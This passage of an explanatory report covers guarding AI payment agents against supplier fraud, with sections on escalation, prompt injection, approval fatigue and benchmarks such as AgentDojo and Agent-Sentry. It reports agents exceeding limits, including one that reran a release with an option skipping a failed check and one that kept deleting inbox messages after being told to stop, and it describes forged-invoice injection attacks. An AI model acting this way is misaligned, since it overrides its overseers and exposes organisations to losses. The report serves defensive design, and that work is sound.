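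1. Ordinary software detects the crossed limit. It compares the account number in every action the agent attempts with the account the supplier has confirmed, and any difference fires the trigger before the action takes effect. This works even if the agent sees nothing unusual in the email.
2. The software freezes both the supplier's record and the payment. If it froze only the payment, the new account could stay on record and receive next week's money. If it froze only the record, the agent might still send a one-off transfer to the new account. The freeze has to come before the question: *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that asking a person after an irreversible action is notification, not control.
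3. The software assembles the evidence. The reviewer needs the original email with the sender's full address, the date that sender first made contact, the invoices due, the result of any payee name check and the supplier's phone number from the contract. The software copies all of this from the source records. An agent's summary might repeat the criminal's story in more persuasive words, so the reviewer should read it last, if at all.
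4. The software sends the case to somebody who has not dealt with the request, chosen from a fixed list. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents usually ask their own users for approval, which blurs the line between user and overseer. In accounts payable, that user could be the clerk who has been emailing the impostor for months.
5. The reviewer verifies the change with a callback. The agent neither makes the call nor supplies the number.
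6. The software executes only what the reviewer approved, which means this account for this supplier and these invoices, up to a set date. It compares the details again at the moment of payment and cancels the approval if any have changed.
7. If nobody answers, the payment stays stopped. The software reminds the reviewer, tries a deputy, and alerts a manager before the invoice is due.

*Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a similar approval step for agents that change software, in which the system stores each approval with the evidence the person reviewed. The paper also points out that an agent can easily bypass this step if it holds a credential for the final action. So the agent shouldn't have the town's bank login, and only the software that checks approvals should be able to send a payment.

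The state variables in the Mastercard system suggest a simple way to build this. The supplier's record could have one field for the requested account and another for the confirmed account. The agent could write to the first field, but the number could be copied into the second only after a recorded callback. The payment software would read only the second field.

Other designs also stop when nobody answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ends its process if automated checks repeatedly block it and there is nobody to ask. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification sets out points at which software can allow, warn about, deny or escalate an agent's actions. It also calls for blocking the action if the check itself fails. The simulated Brazilian banks described earlier let unanswered transfers through, but they were handling instant payments, whereas most supplier invoices are due weeks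 after they arrive.

### Why an agent should not control its own limits

*Prompt injection* is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its employer's instructions and a stranger's email as text in the same input, and it can't always distinguish the instructions it should follow. A criminal could write on a forged invoice that the finance director has approved the new account and raised the contractor's limit. If the agent has a tool for changing limits, that text might be enough to make it raise the limit.

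*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, notes that traditional protections for payment credentials assume a human holder who can recognise such manipulation. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* warns of the same danger when companies let agents manage purchasing and money.

An agent can also get around a limit when no criminal is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that tried to release software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skipped the check, apparently just to finish the job. A payment agent blocked by a $50,000 limit could split an $80,000 invoice into two payments for the same reason. The limits should therefore be kept in a system the agent can't change, and they should include a running total for each account.

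Telling an agent to ask first is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Even a model built only to check permission can get it wrong. Anthropic built a classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions before they take effect. In a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user authorised, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

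An email can start a request, but approval has to come from a reviewer who has signed in to the payment system, because months of emails with an impostor would contain many sentences that look like permission. Even an email from the finance director doesn't count as approval, since a criminal might control that mailbox.

### Fixed limits and the model's own judgement

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that combines judgement with fixed limits. The agent should stop if

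*p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds *B*,

where *p* is its estimated chance of success, *τ* is the lowest acceptable chance and *B* is the amount it may spend alone. Any one of these conditions is enough. With *B* at $10,000, an agent that is 99% sure about an $80,000 payment still has to stop. If the three were combined into one score, its confidence could outweigh the amount, in the way that a genuine invoice outweighed an unfamiliar account in Mobile.

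Taken literally, the rule would stop every supplier payment, because bank transfers are hard to reverse. A more useful version would count a payment as irreversible only if it goes to an account the supplier hasn't confirmed. If the town overpays its real contractor, it can usually deduct the money from the next invoice.

Fixed limits are easy to test and audit, and nothing a criminal writes in an email can change them. But *SoK* observes that loose limits permit large unauthorised payments and tight ones obstruct legitimate work. Fixed limits also cover only what somebody anticipated. An agent that has read forty of a contractor's invoices might notice that the next one bills for a road the town resurfaced last year. If that invoice is below every limit and payable to the confirmed account, only judgement can stop it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) allows for both checkpoints that designers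 set in advance and requests that the agent makes when it is uncertain.

Relying on the agent's judgement is risky because that judgement depends partly on text the criminal wrote. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent escalate an action when its confidence is low, but adds that very high confidence in an ambiguous situation can also be suspicious, because somebody may have manipulated the agent into appearing certain.

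It is safer to let the agent add a stop for human approval but never cancel one. Letting it waive some callbacks could save money. In the earlier example of 2,000 changes a year, skipping calls about unflagged changes saved money if the detector flagged at least 62% of frauds, and a good model might do better than that. But the saving depends on criminals not adapting. Once somebody finds wording that gets past a widely used model, the same email could work on every organisation that relies on it, and the share of frauds the model flags could fall sharply without warning.

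### How often people approve without looking

Stopping to ask protects the money only if the person who answers pays attention. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands that could delete files or send data elsewhere. Early in 2026, Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a figure of 97% by August.

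A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, and only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused six of the 116 it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. The gap between the classifier and the testers is very large, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in the result and the testers having no files of their own to lose.

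If an approval button worked this badly for bank-detail changes, it would stop about 0.5 of the example's four frauds a year, compared with 3.6 for the callback.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people with no software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the participants' instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these. The kind of requests they saw may explain much of the difference. They reviewed only a few, all in plain language, and more than a third were unwanted, while the coding testers had to find one bad command among dozens of technical ones.

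Another group in the same experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions. Participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 that went through. The experiment can't show why they approved so many. They felt just as much in control as the others did. Choosing "ask" probably feels cautious, but it only postpones the decision.

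A 2026 study by Anthropic found that new users let its coding agent, Claude Code, run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience, The Decoder reported. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. That may be a sensible way to supervise coding, where much of the work can be undone, but someone who interrupts a payment agent after noticing a strange transfer may already have lost the money.

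*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. People who had no trouble presumably filed no report, so these figures don't measure how common the problem is. They suggest, though, that the number of requests and their wording matter.

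### Fewer and better interruptions

If an accounts payable agent asked permission for each of five steps on 3,000 invoices a month, it would make 15,000 requests, alongside the example's 167 or so bank-detail changes. Only about one request in 90 would concern a changed account, and staff would have got used to pressing "approve" long before one arrived. The organisation can avoid this by deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval.

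| What the agent attempts | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Read an invoice or match it to an order | Lets it proceed |
| Send a routine reply to a supplier's known contact | Waits a few minutes so that staff can cancel it |
| Pay a matched invoice to a confirmed account, within the limits | Lets it proceed and adds the amount to the running total |
| Change a supplier's bank account, phone number or email address | Stops it until a reviewer has made a callback |
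| Pay an account the supplier has not confirmed | Stops it until a reviewer has made a callback |
| Change its own limits or the list of reviewers | Refuses, because only authorised staff can do this |

Treating confirmed and unconfirmed accounts differently follows one of Yan's suggestions, to replace broad "ask" rules with narrower ones for each recipient. The remaining stops are rare and look different from routine work. That should help, since the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) paid more attention to risky or unexpected requests, and one described clicking through repeated requests without looking closely.

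Grouping small decisions into larger ones may also help people pay attention. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A manager might look harder at one weekly payment plan than at 300 separate payments. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, a person approving a plan can't catch an error in its details. One wrong account number among 300 is such an error. Approving the plan can replace approving each routine payment, but the assistant still needs to stop and ask about any changed account.

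A second model could take over many routine approvals, since it doesn't get tired and did far better than the testers at spotting dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A change of bank details deserves the same caution, because a human reviewer can phone the supplier and learn something that isn't in the text the model can read.

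The request should describe the consequence of approval, for example "Pay $80,000 to an account this contractor has never confirmed", instead of showing a supplier code and a field name. The software can also make it harder to approve without calling. It could hide the last four digits of the new account, including in the copy of the email, and require the reviewer to type the digits the supplier reads over the phone. If they don't match, the account stays frozen.

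## Testing whether AI agents stop before a suspect payment

The standard tests of payment agents measure resistance to prompt injection, but supplier fraud doesn't require a planted instruction. A forged invoice can simply list a criminal's account number, and an agent that pays it has done what its employer asked. An agent could therefore do very well on these tests and still pay forged invoices.

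### AgentDojo's banking tasks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated workplace in which an agent uses tools to do jobs for a user. In the banking part, the agent has 11 tools for actions such as reading files and sending money. The user has 16 possible jobs, such as paying a bill stored in a text file, and the attacker has nine possible goals, such as sending as much money as possible to their own account. Pairing each job with each goal gives 144 cases. The attacker's text is in material that the agent has to read to do the job, such as the bill itself.

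AgentDojo scores an agent on three measures: the share of jobs it completes when nobody attacks, the share of attacks under which it completes the job without doing anything the attacker wanted, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which it carries out the attacker's goal. Ordinary code calculates the scores by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards, because a language model acting as judge might also obey the attacker's planted text.

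The original results are now mainly of historical interest. Across banking, office work, workplace messaging and travel booking, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of jobs without an attack and 50% under attack, and carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of cases. Attacks on another model, Command R+, succeeded only 1% of the time, but that model completed just 25% of jobs without an attack. A model that often fails to pay a bill will also fail at many of the attacker's tasks, so a low attack success rate means little without the two job completion rates.

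One effective defence had the agent choose its tools before reading any outside material. An agent asked only to summarise emails, for example, would then be unable to send any. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%, but it offers little protection for an agent that pays bills, because that agent needs the payment tool. In 17% of all cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

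### Scores for newer models

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo with the same hostile text in two places. It appeared either in a tool's output, where the wording of an invoice would appear, or in the tool's description, which tells the agent what the tool is for. The table gives attack success rates on the banking tasks for five of the models.

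| Model | Text in returned material | Text in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 28.5% | 41.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 5.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 18.1% |

GPT-5.4 resisted all 144 attacks in returned material, so a well-known kind of planted instruction in an invoice would probably fail against it. The first column is more relevant to invoices because a criminal posing as a supplier usually can't edit a tool's description. Both columns matter to an organisation that connects its agent to tools written by other companies.

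Defences can still interfere with ordinary work. In a smaller banking test with three models, a filter that withheld tools stopped every attack in both places, but the share of ordinary jobs completed fell from 65% to 27%.

A score near zero on a fixed set of attacks can also be misleading. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on their own failures, which cut the success rate of attacks on one model from 17% to about 1% on AgentDojo. The paper then used a simpler benchmark to test attack software that adapts to its target. These attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against an earlier defence that had led the field, and less than 20% of the time against the new one. Criminals adapt too, so adaptive tests are closer to real conditions.

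Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a three-week competition in which 464 people made over 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and new successes kept coming at a roughly constant rate until the end.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on a newer model, uses attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions. These attacks cover coding and computer use as well as unauthorised payments. When the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one worked was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attacks planted in outside material. The figure for 15 attempts is more useful to an accounts payable department, because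 a criminal can send many invoices.

### How Agent-Sentry traces a payment's details

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) puts a separate program between the agent and its tools instead of making the model itself more resistant to manipulation. The agent must report where every detail of each action came from. A payment's amount might come from the user's request and its account number from a file that an outsider could have written. Because the agent could be mistaken or manipulated, the program partly checks these reports against the original text.

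The program then makes up to three checks.

1. It compares the order of the agent's actions and the sources of their details with earlier runs. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
2. If the action is unclear, the program looks up details such as the account number in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action if the values are known and come from trusted sources.
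3. A language model decides whatever is left. It reads the user's request, the proposed action and short excerpts from the untrusted material.

No person takes part in any of these decisions. In the headline result, Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of attacks that had worked on the unprotected agent and allows 95.1% of legitimate runs, but Sequeira and colleagues fitted that version to the same runs they tested it on. The table also includes Agent-Sentry's results on runs that were not used for fitting, along with results for two rival systems. Progent enforces written rules about each tool, and CaMeL works out the permitted steps from the user's request.

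| System | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, fixed patterns, same runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, fixed patterns, new runs | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier, new runs | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% |

These figures combine AgentDojo with a related benchmark. On new banking runs alone, the version with fixed patterns blocked 91.9% of attacks and allowed every legitimate run, while the trained classifier blocked 90.3% of attacks and allowed only 66.7% of legitimate runs. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because there were at most a few dozen legitimate banking runs.

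The classifier did far better on a larger set of runs that Sequeira and colleagues generated themselves, blocking 98.7% of banking attacks and allowing 97.9% of legitimate banking runs. Both the extra training data and the wording of the requests helped. Many of their simulated users stated at least one sensitive detail, such as the account to pay, whereas a typical AgentDojo user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. A legitimate payment looks much more like an attack when all its details come from the file.

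A careless organisation might use an invoice agent the same way. It could avoid much of the problem by letting the agent take the amount from the invoice but the account number only from the vendor master file.

### A forged invoice with no instruction in it

Sequeira and colleagues explain the third check with a legitimate bill. A user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file lists an account number that the program has never seen. The first two checks aren't enough to decide whether to allow the payment, because the number is new and comes from an untrusted source. The language model should allow it, since the user asked for this bill to be paid and the number appears where bills normally list one. If somebody has added an instruction to use another account, the model should block the payment, because bills don't normally contain such instructions.

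Now suppose a criminal sends the town a copy of its road contractor's $80,000 invoice with only the account number changed. As with the legitimate bill, the number is new, comes from an untrusted source and appears in the usual place, and the invoice gives the agent no orders. Everything that led the model to accept the legitimate bill is also true of the forgery. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't reliably stop such an invoice.

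A more capable model would help only if the forger had made a mistake, such as misspelling the contractor's name. If two invoices differ only in the digits of the account number, the text can't show which account belongs to the contractor. Somebody has to check with the contractor or a bank.

In AgentDojo, the agent completes the bill-paying task by sending the money to the account in the bill, so an agent that held the payment until someone confirmed the account by phone would fail. That is reasonable in a test of prompt injection, but a developer who trained an agent to raise this score could be teaching it to pay new accounts without checking them.

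Official definitions have the same limit. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agent hijacking as the use of ordinary-looking data that contains malicious instructions. A false account number is malicious data, but it contains no instructions.

The difference also affects defences that fix the agent's plan in advance. In *IPIGUARD*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the agent list its actions before reading outside material, and blocked any new action that could change something. They recognised that if the user has already asked for a payment, an attacker only needs to change the recipient. Their remedy lets the agent respond to a planted instruction with a pretend payment. The program reports that the payment succeeded, and the agent returns to the real job. But a plain account number contains no instruction to prompt a pretend payment, so the agent uses it in the real one.

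An and colleagues advise against telling agents to follow whatever instructions a document contains, because a planted instruction then looks like part of the user's own request. This is another reason to pay invoices using the account number in the organisation's own records.

### What these defences can protect

Defences against prompt injection still matter in accounts payable, because a planted instruction can do more damage than a false account number. It might lead the agent to send money when there is no invoice, or to tell a reviewer that somebody has already made the callback. Strict permissions prevent some of this, and a model that resists planted instructions makes the rest less likely. These defences help stop criminals from using the agent to bypass the organisation's checks, but the organisation still needs to check who owns the account.

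Tracing where payment details came from is more directly useful. A new account number from an untrusted document should trigger a callback, and Agent-Sentry's first two checks can detect it. An organisation could keep those checks and send unclear payments to a person instead of a language model. In the larger set of runs, 17.2% of banking decisions reached the language model under the fixed patterns and 1.0% under the trained classifier. Reviewing only 1.0% of decisions would save staff time, but the classifier decided nearly everything itself, possibly including some payments to new accounts. It is safer to compare every payment with the supplier's confirmed account, as the escalation sequence described earlier does.

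The trace also has to go back far enough to show how the account number entered the supplier records and whether a callback confirmed it. In Baltimore, the false account was already in the city's own supplier records when the payments went out, so a program that trusted those records would have detected nothing wrong.

### How often agents ask before paying

Developers also measure how often their agents ask for permission. OpenAI introduced Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025 with a policy of requiring explicit confirmation before financial transactions and certain other actions. It later reported confirmation rates of 92% for the first version and 94% for the next, across all the kinds of action it tested. The newer version asked before every financial transaction in the test.

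OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 scores between 0.98 and 1.00 for financial transactions, where 1.00 presumably means that the model always asked for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored lowest. If an agent failed to ask about 2% of 3,000 invoices a month, it would pay 60 of them without approval. An organisation can prevent this with ordinary software that requires approval before any transfer, as the Malaysian bank's system does. How often the model asks matters most when no other check can stop the payment, for instance when it shops on a website using a stored card.

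The newer GPT-6 Astra tests are harder. They put the agent in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, but always leave a safe way to finish the job. The table shows the rate of unauthorised transactions with and without a written policy telling the agent when to ask.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
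| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Without a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation, Astra is much more careful than the older models. With the policy, which users get by default, Astra is only slightly better than Terra. Sol's 7.4% also shows that a model can score 0.98 on the simpler confirmation test and still do poorly in confusing situations.

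A high confirmation rate would not have protected Baltimore or Mobile, because staff there believed the new account was genuine. Needless questions also don't lower the rate, so an agent that asked about everything would score 100%.

### A test for changed supplier details

A fair test would put the whole payment system, both the agent and the software around it, in a simulated accounts payable department with an inbox, a vendor master file, invoices and a payment tool. When the system stopped a case, a simulated reviewer would call the supplier on the old number and catch nine frauds in ten, as in the earlier calculations.

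The test could use 300 false changes of bank details, 300 honest ones and 2,000 routine invoices payable to confirmed accounts. Some false changes would arrive by email and others would appear only on an invoice. A few would include planted instructions. Some should contain mistakes that real criminals make, such as a slightly wrong email domain, but at least half should be matched with an honest change that has identical documents. A system couldn't tell these pairs apart from the text alone, so it couldn't do well just by recognising the style of the forgeries.

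Fraud would be far more common in this mixture than in real life, because a realistic four frauds would be too few to estimate how many the system misses. Starting the agent afresh on every case keeps it from noticing how common fraud is, and weighting the results then restores the real proportions. In the earlier example, an organisation handles 2,000 changes a year, four of them false, and 36,000 invoices. Each false change in the test therefore counts as 4/300 of a fraud, each honest change as about 6.7 changes, and each routine invoice as 18 invoices.

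The test score is the yearly cost, with separate figures for money lost, staff time and delay. At a net loss of $56,000 per fraud, each false change that the system pays in the test adds about $750 to the yearly cost. Each routine invoice that it stops for a $40 callback adds $720. A test that counted only missed frauds would therefore leave out unnecessary callbacks, which add nearly as much to the cost.

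The table shows how four systems would score. As before, a callback costs $30 in staff time and $10 in delay. For the system that asks for approval without a callback, each approval takes a minute, which costs $1, and people catch 13.6% of frauds. That figure is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused.

| What the system does | Staff time | Delay | Net loss to fraud | Total |
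|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays every invoice as written | $0 | $0 | $224,000 | $224,000 |
| Asks for approval of everything, with no callback | $38,000 | $0 | $193,500 | $231,500 |
| Stops every changed account for a callback | $60,000 | $20,000 | $22,400 | $102,400 |
| Does the same, and also stops 1% of routine invoices | $70,800 | $23,600 | $22,400 | $116,800 |

The system that asks about everything would have a perfect confirmation rate and the highest cost. The 13.6% figure behind that result comes from people supervising a coding agent, so accounts payable staff might do better. A trial in which clerks reviewed a normal week's requests, with a few false ones mixed in, would give a better figure.

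The test should also report the longest delays in days, since the average can be low even when a small firm waited two weeks for its money. The figure for money lost should include every payment made before the real supplier would have complained.

Running the test should be cheap. AgentDojo's 629 cases cost about $35 to run on GPT-4o in 2024, and at the same price per case these 2,600 would cost about $145. Writing convincing documents would cost more, and somebody would have to keep writing new ones. If developers could train on the published cases, scores would rise without the agents becoming safer, so the organisers should keep some cases private and let testers revise the forgeries after seeing which failed to fool the agents.
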